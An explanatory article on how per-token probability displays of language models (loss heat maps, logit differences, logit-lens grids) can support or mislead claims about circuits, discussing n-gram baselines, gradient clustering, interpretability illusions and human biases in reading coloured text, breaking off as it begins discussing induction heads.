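# Per-token probability displays as evidence for circuits in language models

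## What a probability display shows and what a circuit is

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each token that might come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, often with the preceding space attached, so " an" is a single token. A probability display is any picture of those probabilities at each position in the text, such as coloured text, a bar chart, a line plot or a heat map.

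Researchers who want to know how a language model does something tend to make a per-token probability display early on. It takes one run of the model and shows at a glance where the model gives a high probability to, say, a closing bracket or the second half of a surname. Many of these researchers are looking for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they claim carries out a specified behaviour. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer a neural network's computations into steps that a person can follow. A display contains none of those steps, but it can lead researchers towards or away from them, depending a good deal on the arithmetic behind it and how it is drawn.

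### Logits, probabilities and loss

At each position the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit $z_i$ and divides by the sum over the whole vocabulary:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the text so far is "She ate" and only three tokens exist, with logits of 3 for " an", 2 for " a" and 1 for " the". The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 30.2. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

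| Token | Logit | Probability | Loss if it comes next (nats) | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability after top-2 filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| " an" | 3 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| " a" | 2 | 0.24 | 1.41 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| " the" | 1 | 0.09 | 2.41 | 0.02 | 0 |

In logarithms the softmax is a subtraction:

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The second term is the same for every token, so it cancels when one compares two of them. The difference between their log-probabilities therefore equals the difference between their logits, which is called the logit difference. The logit for " an" is 1 higher than the logit for " a", which makes " an" $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely. A single logit means little by itself, because adding 10 to all three logits leaves every probability unchanged.

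Because of this cancellation, a logit difference does not show how likely either token is. Suppose the toy model has a fourth token, " some", with a logit of 8. The probability of " an" drops from 0.67 to under 0.01, so the model will almost never write it, but its logit is still exactly 1 higher than that of " a". Nanda raises this problem in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, about a well-known test sentence in which John and Mary go to the shops and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. Comparing the logits of the two names shows that the model prefers " Mary" to " John", but not whether it ranks a word like " the" above both. Anyone who reports a logit difference should probably also give the plain probabilities.

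For text that already exists, the number usually plotted is the per-token loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. If " an" follows "She ate", the loss is 0.41, and if " the" follows, it is 2.41. Losses add up along a text because a language model breaks the probability of a whole sequence into a product of next-token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*), and the logarithm of a product is a sum. A word of several tokens therefore spreads its probability over all of them, which can mislead readers of coloured text. A surname that the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley" can show one high-loss token followed by two low-loss ones, and readers can learn almost nothing from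 the pale colour of "ley" about how likely the name was.

Loss also does not depend on how the model spread its probability over the tokens that did not appear. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, depends on the whole distribution. It is the average loss if the next token were drawn from the model's own probabilities, and in the toy example it is 0.83 nats. A heat map of loss gives two positions with the same high loss the same color, even if their entropies differ. At a low-entropy position, that loss means the model strongly favored other tokens, while at a high-entropy position it may only mean that many continuations were reasonable.

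The last two columns of the table show the effects of sampling settings. Programs that generate text often adjust the model's distribution before drawing a token. Temperature divides every logit by a constant, so at 0.5 all the differences double and " an" rises to 0.87. Top-k filtering keeps the k most likely tokens, sets the rest to zero and rescales what remains. After top-2 filtering, " the" has a probability of zero and an infinite loss, although its probability in the model's original output was 0.09. The displayed numbers therefore depend on whether the software recorded them before or after these adjustments. vLLM is an open-source program for running language models. According to its *v1 guide*, version 1 by default returns log-probabilities from the raw output, before temperature or penalties, so they differ from the probabilities used for sampling. Other software may record them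 after the adjustments, and readers can't tell which from the display alone.

### The shift of one position

A model computes its prediction for a token at the token before it. In "She ate an apple", the model computes the probability of " apple" at " an", and its output at " apple" is a prediction of the next token. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2016) accounted for this shift when they defined errors for character-level models in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*. They counted a character as an error if the model had given it a probability below 0.5 "on the previous time step".

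Tools differ in where they display a token's probability. Many show it on the token being predicted. *Delphi 1e22 (9.7B)*, a web tool named after the 9.7-billion-parameter model it uses, colours each token by its own loss and leaves the first token unscored because nothing precedes it. Other tools show the prediction at the position where the model made it, so a column with the input token " an" at the bottom has the predicted token " apple" at the top.

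Whether a display colours the predicted token or the token before it matters a lot to someone looking for a circuit, but hardly at all to someone who only wants to see which words in a text were surprising. If a heat map gives " apple" a striking colour, the internal values that produced that colour are at " an", so a researcher who inspects the values at " apple" is looking one column too far to the right. This mistake is easy to make when a display does not state which of the two tokens it colours.

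### The main forms and their history

An early example appears in the blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, where Karpathy (2015) trained recurrent networks to predict text one character at a time. These networks read text step by step and carry a memory forward. Under each character of a Wikipedia passage, Karpathy printed the network's top five guesses for the next character, with likelier guesses in darker red. In some stretches, such as the letters of "http://www.", the top guess had a very high probability.

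The same picture also coloured the characters of the passage from blue to green according to the activity of one unit inside the network. One such unit was active inside web addresses and quiet outside them. Another switched off sharply after the first "w" of "www", and Karpathy suggested that the network might use it to count how far it was into the sequence. He then called many of these conclusions "slightly hand-wavy", since the network spreads its internal state over a very large number of units. This caution was fair, because a display can show that a unit's activity and the network's predictions vary together over the same text, but that falls well short of identifying a mechanism.

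The most familiar probability display is now probably text coloured by how well the model predicted each word. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) built one, *GLTR*, to help people recognise machine-written text. By default, it shades a word green if it ranks among the model's ten most likely words, yellow if it is in the top 100, red if it is in the top 1,000 and purple beyond that. A second overlay shows the word's probability relative to that of the top candidate, and a tooltip lists the model's top five predictions. Text generated by a large GPT-2 model was mostly green and yellow, while human writing had much more red and purple. In a test, 35 students judged correctly 54% of the time without the colours and 72% with them.

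Two details of GLTR, a detection tool, also matter for the study of circuits. The published version scored text with the smallest GPT-2, of 117 million parameters, even when the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 had written it. The colours reflect the predictions of the model scoring the text, regardless of who or what wrote it. The tool could also run BERT, a model that fills in a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. A BERT heat map looks just like a GPT-2 heat map but does not show next-token predictions.

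Displays that colour text by token probability have appeared repeatedly. Willison (2023), in *A token-wise likelihood visualizer for GPT-2*, pointed to a video essay by Linus Lee that colours each word by how unlikely it was under GPT-2. The Delphi heat map does the same for a newer model and shows each token's exact loss and probability on hover.

Coloured text shows one number per position and leaves out the competing tokens. A bar chart shows the top candidates, but only at a single position. Some tools combine the two. *Llama-Annotate*, by Schultheis and John, shows the confidence for every token of a text together with the alternatives at that position.

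A line plot can instead follow the probability of one chosen token through the whole text, including places where the token does not occur. In "(see the second chapter)", for example, the probability of the closing bracket might be close to zero after "(see", rise a little after " second" and jump after " chapter". Coloured text would show only the last of these values. A line plot is therefore the natural choice for questions about anticipation, which here means a raised probability, or a trace inside the model, of an output that has not yet appeared. Anticipation in this sense does not by itself imply that the model plans.

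A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a grid display has one axis for the layers and one for the positions in the text. To fill the cells for intermediate layers, a tool has to convert the model's internal state at each layer into a next-token prediction. The simplest method is the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step early. *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) prints the most likely token in each cell and shades the cell by that token's probability or, if the user prefers, by entropy. It puts the input token at the bottom of each column and the predicted next token at the top, whereas AIRI's *LLM-Microscope* puts the deeper layers at the bottom. When the shading shows probability, it refers to each cell's own most likely token, so two dark neighbouring cells can stand for different tokens, and a dark column doesn't necessarily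 mean that the prediction stayed the same across layers.

### How the scale changes the picture

Even when the form of the display is fixed, the same numbers can look dramatic or flat. A token whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 becomes ten times as likely but gains only 0.009, while one that rises from 0.50 to 0.91 gains 0.41 but becomes less than twice as likely.

| Rise in probability | Change on a linear scale | Change in log-odds | Fall in loss (nats) |
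| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.009 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.50 to 0.91 | 0.41 | 2.3 | 0.6 |

Log-odds are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the token comes next. The two rises are equal in log-odds. On a linear probability scale, the second is about 45 times as large as the first, but the first reduces loss by nearly four times as much as the second.

Under the softmax formula, a token's log-odds equal its own logit minus a term that depends only on the other tokens' logits. So if a component of the model adds 2.3 to one token's logit and leaves the others unchanged, that token's log-odds rise by 2.3 wherever they started. The same component could therefore have caused both of these equal rises in log-odds by making the same contribution on two different prompts. On a linear heat map, a researcher would see its effect in the second case and very likely miss it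 in the first.

*Delphi 1e22 (9.7B)* uses a fixed colour scale in nats so that different texts are comparable. It shows every token with a probability below 0.01 in full red, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 doesn't change the colour. GLTR colours tokens by rank instead. A token is green at both 0.50 and 0.91, so that large linear rise is invisible, but a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 may change the colour, depending on how many other tokens it overtakes.

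Rank and probability hold different information. Gehrmann and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate human from generated documents and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier that used the four rank colours under GPT-2 scored 0.87. The one that used average probability scored 0.71, though its score varied widely between test splits (plus or minus 0.25).

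Linear probability is the right scale for showing what the model is likely to write. Log-odds or logit differences are better for showing what its parts contributed, because the parts act on logits.

### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers, and only a few of their parts matter for what follows. The model first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Each layer then adds to that vector:

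$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $x^{l}$ is the vector at one position after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads, and $m^{l}$ is the output of its MLP, a small feed-forward network. The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way layers pass information to each other.

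Attention heads move information between positions. At each token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, takes information from their residual streams in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the current token's stream. An MLP layer works on each position separately, and its input includes what the heads have added there. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream at each position into logits, and the softmax converts these into probabilities. The probability of a token is therefore computed from a single vector, the final residual stream at the position before it.

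Because the layers only add their outputs together, the logits are also a sum. Ferrando and colleagues write this sum with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original token vector, leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation. A logit difference splits in the same way, and much of its appeal is that one can see how much each component contributed to the lead of " an" over " a".

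Different contributions can also add up to the same total. A lead of 1 could come from a single head that adds 1, from a head that adds 3 and an MLP layer that subtracts 2, or from forty components that each add a fortieth. All of these give probabilities of 0.67 and 0.24, so the display looks the same in each case. Even the full list of terms covers only direct contributions. A head may affect the output mainly by adding information to the residual stream that a later head uses, and that effect is then counted in the later head's term.

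### What counts as a circuit

Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the standard formal definition, which treats the model as a graph of connected nodes and a circuit as a sub-graph responsible for a specific behaviour. Originally the nodes were features, meaning directions or units in the model that respond to a recognisable property of the text. Later studies also used whole components, such as attention heads, as nodes. The term is still used loosely. Nanda calls it "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined", and distinguishes the end-to-end circuit, which runs from the input tokens to the output. A probability display could bear most directly on this kind of circuit, since it shows the output end.

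The textbook example of a circuit is the induction circuit, in which two connected attention heads continue a repeated sequence. Elhage and colleagues found it in small attention-only models. Rai and colleagues illustrate it with a text that mentions "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mr D". The surname is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". At the first "urs", a previous-token head writes into the residual stream that the preceding token was "D". At the second "D", an induction head in a later layer attends to the position with that information and raises the logit of the token there, "urs", as the next token.

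This behaviour is easy to spot on a loss heat map, where "urs" has a high loss the first time and a low loss the second. But a model that has memorised the surname from the Harry Potter novels might give "urs" a high probability after "Mr D" without using the earlier mention. A low loss on the first "urs" is evidence of such memorisation. If the loss is high on the first "urs" and low on the second, something in the model uses the earlier text, and memory of the novels alone doesn't explain the drop. Output probabilities are enough to provide this evidence, but it still fits many mechanisms besides the two-head one. For instance, a model could detect that the text is about Harry Potter and only then draw on what it has memorised.

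Some tools blur the difference between displaying probabilities and showing a circuit. Columbia University's *TokenProbe* is described as visualizing "how language models think in real-time", but it displays token-by-token predictions, their distributions and the alternatives. Other tools examine the model's internals. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) starts from a selected prediction and traces back which attention heads and neurons contributed most to it, so the user inspects a head only where it contributed. The tool estimates importance from the sizes of these contributions. Unlike ablation and activation patching, it does not disable or swap parts of the model to see whether the prediction changes.

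A probability display shows what a model predicts and where in the text it does so, while a circuit claim is about how the model makes the prediction. In the Dursley case, the claim is that a particular earlier head marks "urs" as following "D", that a later head uses the mark, and that removing either head would make the second "urs" improbable again.

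## Reading one model's predictions on ordinary text

A circuit claim needs a behaviour to explain, and researchers often find one by running a model on ordinary text and looking for tokens that it predicts unexpectedly well. Nanda has published a lot of advice on this, mostly for newcomers working with small models such as GPT-2. The procedure doesn't depend on the model's size, since it uses only prompts and output probabilities. But it is easy to do badly because a confident prediction usually has several possible explanations, and the most interesting one is often wrong.

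### From a well-predicted token to a minimal pair

In one of his examples, Nanda reports that GPT-2 Small is pretty good at continuing "The Acrobatic Circus Group (ACG) and the Ringmaster Friendship Union (" with the acronym "RFU". He seems to have made up both names, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. The obvious guess is that the model takes the first letter of each word in the name.

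The next step is to change the prompt and check whether the predictions still match the guess. "RFU" also stands for the Rugby Football Union, so the letters may be familiar even though the name is not. Changing "Friendship" to "Lantern" avoids this problem, because the rule then requires "RLU". Deleting the first organisation and its "(ACG)" shows whether the model needs an example to imitate. If its predictions get much worse without the example, the guess is missing something important.

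Nanda also recommends looking for inputs where the behaviour fails, because it is easy to come up with an elaborate hypothesis for a simple behaviour. For example, "take the first letter of each word" and "take every capital letter" both give "RFU" for the Ringmaster Friendship Union, but for the MacDonald Friendship Union the first rule gives "MFU" and the second gives "MDFU". A researcher who tries only names like the first can't tell which rule the model follows, or whether it follows either of them.

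Numbered lists and closing brackets, which Nanda also suggests, need other variations. A model that predicts "3" after list items 1 and 2 may be adding one, or it may be reciting a sequence that is very common in its training text. A list that starts at 381 is a better test because far fewer texts contain those numbers in order. A useful test for brackets is to replace "(" with "[" and change nothing else. Nested brackets also help. In "[see the notes (both of them)", the round bracket opened last, but only the square one is still open, so a model that tracks only the latest opening bracket would wrongly predict ")". Nanda points out that GPT-2's training text did not include code, so a failure on brackets in a program may reflect the training data rather than the lack of a mechanism.

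Reading predictions on ordinary text should end in a minimal pair of prompts. The two prompts are as alike as possible and have the same number of tokens, but the correct and incorrect answers are swapped. Nanda's example pairs the Eiffel Tower, which is in Paris, with the Colosseum, which is in Rome. Taking the logit difference between " Paris" and " Rome" removes anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general tendency to name a European capital. Equal length matters later, when activation patching copies internal values from one prompt to the same position in the other.

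For the acronym, a researcher could compare "The Ringmaster Friendship Union (RF", where the next letter should be "U", with "The Ringmaster Friendship Club (RF", where it should be "C". Suppose the logit of "U" is 4 higher than that of "C" on the Union prompt and 2 lower on the Club prompt. The average of 4 and −2 is 1, which is a general preference for "U" regardless of the name. Each final word then shifts the difference by 3 towards its own initial, and a circuit for acronyms would have to produce that shift. The Union prompt alone would have given 4, which combines the shift with the general preference.

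Nanda advises choosing behaviours where the answer is a single token. Once the model has the first token of a longer answer, the remaining tokens are much easier to predict and may depend on other, simpler circuits. For example, GPT-2 Small can continue "Katy Johnson <" with "katy_johnson", the start of an email address. If the tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, splits "katy" into "k" and "aty", a high probability for "aty" may come more from spelling than from the email pattern. Two candidate answers may also share their first token, so comparing first tokens can't distinguish them. The acronym pair avoids both problems by including "RF" in the prompt and testing only the last letter, provided the tokeniser keeps the letters apart. The result then covers only the last letter, and the model could produce the "R" in some other way.

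Nanda acknowledges that this advice favours easy cases. He recommends starting with the smallest model that can do the task, and choosing problems that a short program could solve, with two natural answers and a structure that is common in training text. He also writes that the real aim is research on less cherry-picked problems. The circuits that researchers find this way are therefore a poor sample for judging how much of a model's behaviour has a simple explanation.

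### Cheaper explanations of a confident prediction

Before proposing a circuit, a researcher needs to rule out mundane explanations for a high probability, such as token frequency. Suppose " the" makes up 5% of a corpus and the model gives it a probability of 0.09 at some position. The context has raised its log-probability by only 0.6 nats over the base rate. A word that makes up 0.001% of the corpus and gets the same 0.09 has gained 9.1 nats, but a heat map of probability shows both in the same colour. Subtracting the logarithm of each token's overall frequency from its log-probability reveals the difference. Comparing a minimal pair of prompts also helps control for frequency, because a fixed preference for a common token is present in both.

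Some tokens are easy to predict because they finish a word that the text has already begun, like the "ley" of "Dursley". To account for this, one can print the token boundaries and either leave out tokens that continue a word or add up the losses over each whole word. It also helps to check that both answers in a comparison are one token long. If an answer takes two tokens, the probability shown for its first token is the combined probability of every word that starts with that token.

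A model may also have memorised the passage, as it may have done with the Harry Potter novels. This can happen with obscure text too, and Nanda notes that GPT-2 has sometimes memorised even people's contact information. Text written after the model's training data ended is safer, and so is text the researcher makes up. A researcher who has to keep the passage can check for memorisation by changing a name or number that shouldn't affect the prediction. If the prediction depends on a general rule, it should stay the same, but a memorised one may change.

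Often the simplest explanation is that certain words tend to occur together. After "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is", GPT-2 predicts " French". Nanda warns that this may not be factual recall, because a model can learn that French-sounding names go with the word "French" without storing anything about the actress. A person with a French-sounding name and a different mother tongue would make a good test case. For words that stand next to each other, the usual control is an n-gram baseline, which predicts a token by counting what followed the same few tokens in the training text:

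$$R(t \mid C) = \frac{\text{number of times } C \text{ occurs followed by } t}{\text{number of times } C \text{ occurs followed by any token}}$$

Here $C$ is the short run of preceding tokens and $t$ is the candidate next token. If "Once upon a" occurs 1,000 times and " time" follows it 990 times, the baseline gives " time" a probability of 0.99. If a language model also gives it 0.99, a table of counts could have produced the same prediction.

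### How often n-gram rules match a transformer

Such a baseline can account for a large share of a small transformer's predictions. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) trained a 160-million-parameter model on TinyStories, simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia. He compared their predictions with those of rules that use up to seven preceding tokens. A rule can keep a token, drop it or treat it as a wildcard. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed exactly those words in the training data, another counts what followed "the dog", and a third counts what followed "the", any single token and then "dog".

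At each position in new text, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities came closest to the transformer's and checked whether the rule and the transformer had the same top token. He also tested a fixed rule, backoff, which uses the longest run of up to seven preceding tokens that occurs in the training text.

| Choice of rule at each position | Rules to choose from | Same top token, TinyStories | Same top token, Wikipedia |
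| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backoff (longest run found in training text) | 1 | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Closest rule that uses a consecutive run | 8 | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| Closest rule that may also drop tokens | 128 | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Closest rule that may also use wildcards | 378 | 78.9% | 67.7% |

The figures in the bottom row are high partly because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the transformer's prediction. With hundreds of rules to pick from, some will match the transformer's top token by luck. He acknowledges that a set with one rule for every word in the vocabulary, each predicting only that word, would match 100% of the time. So he also measured how much probability would have to move between tokens to turn the rule's prediction into the transformer's. On TinyStories this distance averaged 0.47 for backoff and 0.27 for the best of all the rules. On Wikipedia it was 0.60 and 0.39. The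 larger set fits better, but even its best rule puts more than a quarter of the probability on the wrong tokens on average.

Nguyen says his rules describe the transformer but do not explain it, because they give no way to tell in advance which rule will fit at which position. The backoff figures are probably more useful to someone reading a probability display, since nobody adjusted that rule to fit the transformer's predictions. Its top token matched the transformer's at over half of the positions in the children's stories and 44% of those in Wikipedia. A match does not rule out a circuit for the prediction, because the model must still carry out something like the look-up, but the display then gives no reason to suppose that the mechanism is more complex than that.

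Model size made little difference within the range Nguyen tested. On TinyStories, the best rules matched about 78% of top predictions for models of 160 million, 420 million and 1.4 billion parameters, although the larger models predicted the stories better. Nguyen expects leading models to go well beyond n-gram rules, for instance when they write a rhyming poem on request, so it would be a mistake to apply these percentages to the large models of 2026. The method is easier to extend to them. Nguyen mentions infini-gram, a system by Liu and colleagues (2024) that finds the longest matching sequence in a corpus of up to a trillion tokens. However, companies rarely publish their training text, and counts from a substitute corpus can miss phrases that were common in it.

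Nguyen also printed a story as a heat map in which the colour shows how far the best rule's prediction was from the transformer's. At the last word of "Roxy loved to climb", both predicted " play". The rule did so by counting what followed a full stop, then any token, then "loved to", so the prediction alone doesn't show that the model understands what children enjoy. Researchers can use this kind of map to find the positions that n-grams leave unexplained, which ordinary loss colours don't separate from the rest.

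Shortening the context is an easy test that needs no corpus. The researcher gives the model only the last token, then the last two, and so on, and plots the probability of the same answer each time. If two tokens are enough, a word pair probably explains the prediction. If the answer appears only with a long and exact context, the model may be using a distant cue or reproducing memorised text, and changing irrelevant details can help distinguish the two. Nguyen used shortened contexts to study memorisation during training. He trained a model on TinyStories ten times over, until it did worse on new stories, and found that its loss on short contexts eventually rose even for text from the training set. He suggests that memorising whole passages displaced what the model had learned about short phrases.

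### Grouping well-predicted tokens by their gradients

Browsing a model's predictions turns up whatever the researcher happens to notice. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, tried to replace browsing with an automatic search. They theorize that a language model's abilities come in separate units, called quanta, each of which a model either has or hasn't learned. To look for quanta, they grouped tokens that the model seemed to predict in the same way.

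They used gradients to judge whether two predictions depend on the same internal part of the model. The gradient of the loss on a token gives, for each parameter in the model, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. If the model uses the same part to predict two tokens, their gradients should be similar for the parameters in that part and close to zero for irrelevant ones. If the predictions depend on different parts, their gradients should overlap little. Similar gradients are therefore indirect evidence of a shared mechanism, which a display of output probabilities cannot provide.

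Michaud and colleagues took text from the test set of the Pile, a large collection of documents, and ran the smallest Pythia model on it, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. They kept tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability above about 0.90. They excluded any token that completed a three-token sequence found earlier in the document, because simple copying was common and might have crowded out other behaviour. They then took 10,000 of the remaining tokens, compared the gradient directions for every pair, and used a standard clustering program to sort the tokens into 400 groups.

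Many, but not all, of the groups showed a coherent behaviour. Most contained predictions of a single token, but the researchers judged that the examples usually shared a reason for the prediction too. One group continued numerical sequences and included many different numbers, so a shared output token can't explain the grouping. Nanda's numbered lists involve the same behaviour, but this search found it without looking for lists specifically. The same method, applied to a 33-million-parameter TinyStories model and this time using probabilities above 0.5, found groups for " time" after "Once upon a", for the comma after phrases such as "A few moments later", and for nouns that the story had already mentioned.

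Those TinyStories groups need the same controls as any other display. The group for "Once upon a" is an n-gram. In the noun group, one story mentions "the sunflower" twice, and the model later predicts " sun", the first piece of that word, after "rode her bike past the". An ordinary induction head could make this prediction by copying from an earlier "the sunflower". Even the copying filter for the Pile would have kept this example, because the word before "the" differs each time. Michaud and colleagues say that the filter is not very comprehensive.

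Their rule also leaves out the tokens that contribute most to the model's average loss. In the Pythia models, losses near zero are by far the most common, but most of the average loss comes from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 7 nats). Michaud and colleagues took only confident predictions because a model that can't predict a token may have no mechanism for it to find. They also hoped that very low losses would pick out tokens that depend on a single skill, though they call the assumption of one skill per token probably unrealistic.

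Michaud and colleagues tested the clustering on an artificial task where they knew which examples belonged together. Examples of the same subtask had more similar gradients on average, but the sizes of the groups did not follow the true frequencies of the subtasks. The researchers also had to choose the number of groups without much guidance. Group size is therefore an unreliable measure of how often a model uses a skill. They describe the method as not very principled or scalable, and they present the groups as examples for further study, not as mechanisms. Someone looking for a circuit can use such a group as a starting set of prompts, which is better than starting from a few passages that happened to look striking.

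### The reader as a source of error

A researcher who scrolls through coloured text until something stands out has taken a biased sample, even if every number in the picture is correct. If a proposed rule fits one position in 200 by coincidence, a text of 10,000 tokens will contain about 50 such positions, enough to fill a figure with convincing examples. Readers can't judge the figure without knowing how many tokens the researcher looked at and how the examples were chosen. The simplest solution is to decide in advance how to choose the examples, for instance by drawing 50 positions at random from all those with a probability above 0.9, and to show all of them, including those that don't fit the rule.

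Researchers should test the rule itself on text that played no part in suggesting it. A good way is to write the rule as a short program that reads the context and either outputs a token or makes no prediction. Nanda similarly suggests matching a single neuron's behaviour with a text-search pattern and running that pattern over a large amount of text. On held-out text, the researcher can count how often the model predicts the token the program outputs, and how often the model's predictions are just as confident where the program makes none.

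Testing how well a model predicts closing brackets means checking every position where a bracket is open, including the many where the next token was something else. Ordinary loss colours hide false alarms, where the model gives ")" a high probability but another token follows. A model that gave ")" a probability of 0.6 after every noun would seem accurate at the real closing brackets, and its mistakes would show up only as slightly higher losses elsewhere.

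Held-out text from the same source may still not be enough. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the ten sentences in a dataset that most strongly activated each neuron in BERT, a fill-in-the-blank model. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the final layer seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia sentences, it seemed to respond to historical events or to sentences that begin with a date. On novels, its top sentences were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who looked at only one of these datasets would probably have been satisfied with the answer.

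Bolukbasi and colleagues then tested how easily people find patterns. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%) and for 27 of 33 random directions (82%), which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons with no expected meaning. Both found a pattern in only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences (14%), but one of the two saw a pattern in another 11 sets. A single reader therefore has a good chance of finding a pattern in ten random sentences.

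The researchers trace the illusion partly to the datasets, which occupy separate regions of BERT's internal space, and partly to the way the model places similar sentences close together. As a result, the sentences at the extreme of any direction tend to resemble one another. The researchers did not test output probabilities, so their exact percentages may not apply there. But sorting a corpus by the probability of one token and reading the top ten lines is a similar method, and ten contexts from a single corpus can share a topic unrelated to the rule. The researchers advise repeating the analysis on several datasets. Mixing in random examples and having someone label the full set without knowing which ones are random would also help.

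Readers can also misjudge the colours themselves. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers sentences with words in different strengths of red. The colour supposedly showed how much each word had mattered to a model's decision, but the researchers had assigned it at random. Each person rated the importance of one word in each of 150 sentences on a scale from 1 to 7, which gave 7,500 ratings.

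The strength of the colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. Raters also gave higher ratings to longer words, up to about eight characters, perhaps because longer words cover a larger coloured area. They gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences and higher ratings to words with a strong positive or negative meaning. A word's rating also depended on how its colour ranked against the others in the sentence. Some written comments suggest that raters had mixed their own opinion of a word's importance with what the colour showed.

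Word length also affected ratings in a German version with 25 people and in a third study that used real importance scores from a model. In the third study, Schuff and colleagues compared colours with a bar above each word. The bars removed the effect of word length but left most of the other effects, including that of rank.

The colours of neighbouring words also affect how people rate a word. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, ran a similar experiment with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia, and found the word-length effect again. When the colours were random, people's ratings of a word moved towards the colour of the word on its left if the two formed a phrase, as in "New York", and away from the colours of unrelated neighbours. The pattern was different with real importance scores, so the direction of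 the effect is uncertain.

Both experiments showed importance scores to crowdworkers, so the results may not carry over to interpretability researchers reading probabilities. But probability displays use the same kind of coloured text, and training in machine learning seems unlikely to stop the size of a coloured box from affecting people's judgment. The pieces of a split word are even more closely bound together than "New" and "York", so they may be especially easy to misjudge. Researchers can avoid relying on colour by plotting losses as bars or printing the numbers, and by choosing examples with a numerical threshold instead of by eye.

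Some displays make comparison harder by adjusting the colours to each passage. If the highest loss is 2 nats in one passage and 10 in another, a token with a loss of 2 is bright red in the first and pale in the second. The reader may then see a serious failure in an easy text and miss the same failure in a hard one. Jacovi and colleagues avoided this with their real importance scores by dividing every score by the largest one in the whole dataset, so that a shade meant the same thing in every sentence. Losses have no upper limit, so with that method one extreme token could make every other token look pale. A fixed range in nats, as in the Delphi heat map, is safer if the display also prints the colour scale and marks where it cuts off.

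## Comparing predictions between training snapshots and between models

A loss heat map of a single model is full of tokens that almost any model would predict. Researchers can clear most of them away by running two models on the same text and colouring each token by how much the two predictions differ. The two are often snapshots of one model, saved at different points in its training. For a token $x_t$ that follows the text $x_{<t}$, the difference is

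$$\Delta_t = \log p_B(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_A(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where A is the earlier snapshot and B is the later one. This equals A's loss minus B's loss, so a positive value means that B predicts the token better. Some displays subtract the other way round, which swaps the colours. The numbers below are made up.

| Token | Probability under A | Probability under B | Difference (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
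| " time" after "Once upon a" | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| A rare surname, first mention | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| The same surname, second mention | 0.02 | 0.60 | +3.4 |
| A new surname where the first one seemed likely | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.4 |

The difference between the two snapshots' probabilities is near zero in the first row because both predict the phrase well, and in the second because neither can predict the name. The differences in the last two rows suggest that B has started to predict that names will be repeated.

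A token can be blank even if the two snapshots compute the prediction differently. For example, A might have memorized a phrase that B copies from earlier in the text. A token can also have a negative value even if B has forgotten nothing. Because probabilities add up to one, the new surname may have become less likely only because B raised the logit of the old one, so readers need to check B's top candidates as well. B is also usually a little better at nearly everything, and a second pair of snapshots, equally far apart, would show how much of the colour comes from ordinary improvement.

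### A sudden change early in training

The best-known study of this kind, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), asks whether induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic had already analyzed in two-layer models, also explain in-context learning in larger ones. In-context learning here means that a model predicts better as it reads more of a text. Olsson and colleagues measured it with an in-context learning score, which is the average loss at the 500th token minus the average loss at the 50th. The score is negative when the model predicts the later token better, but they usually quote the size of the improvement.

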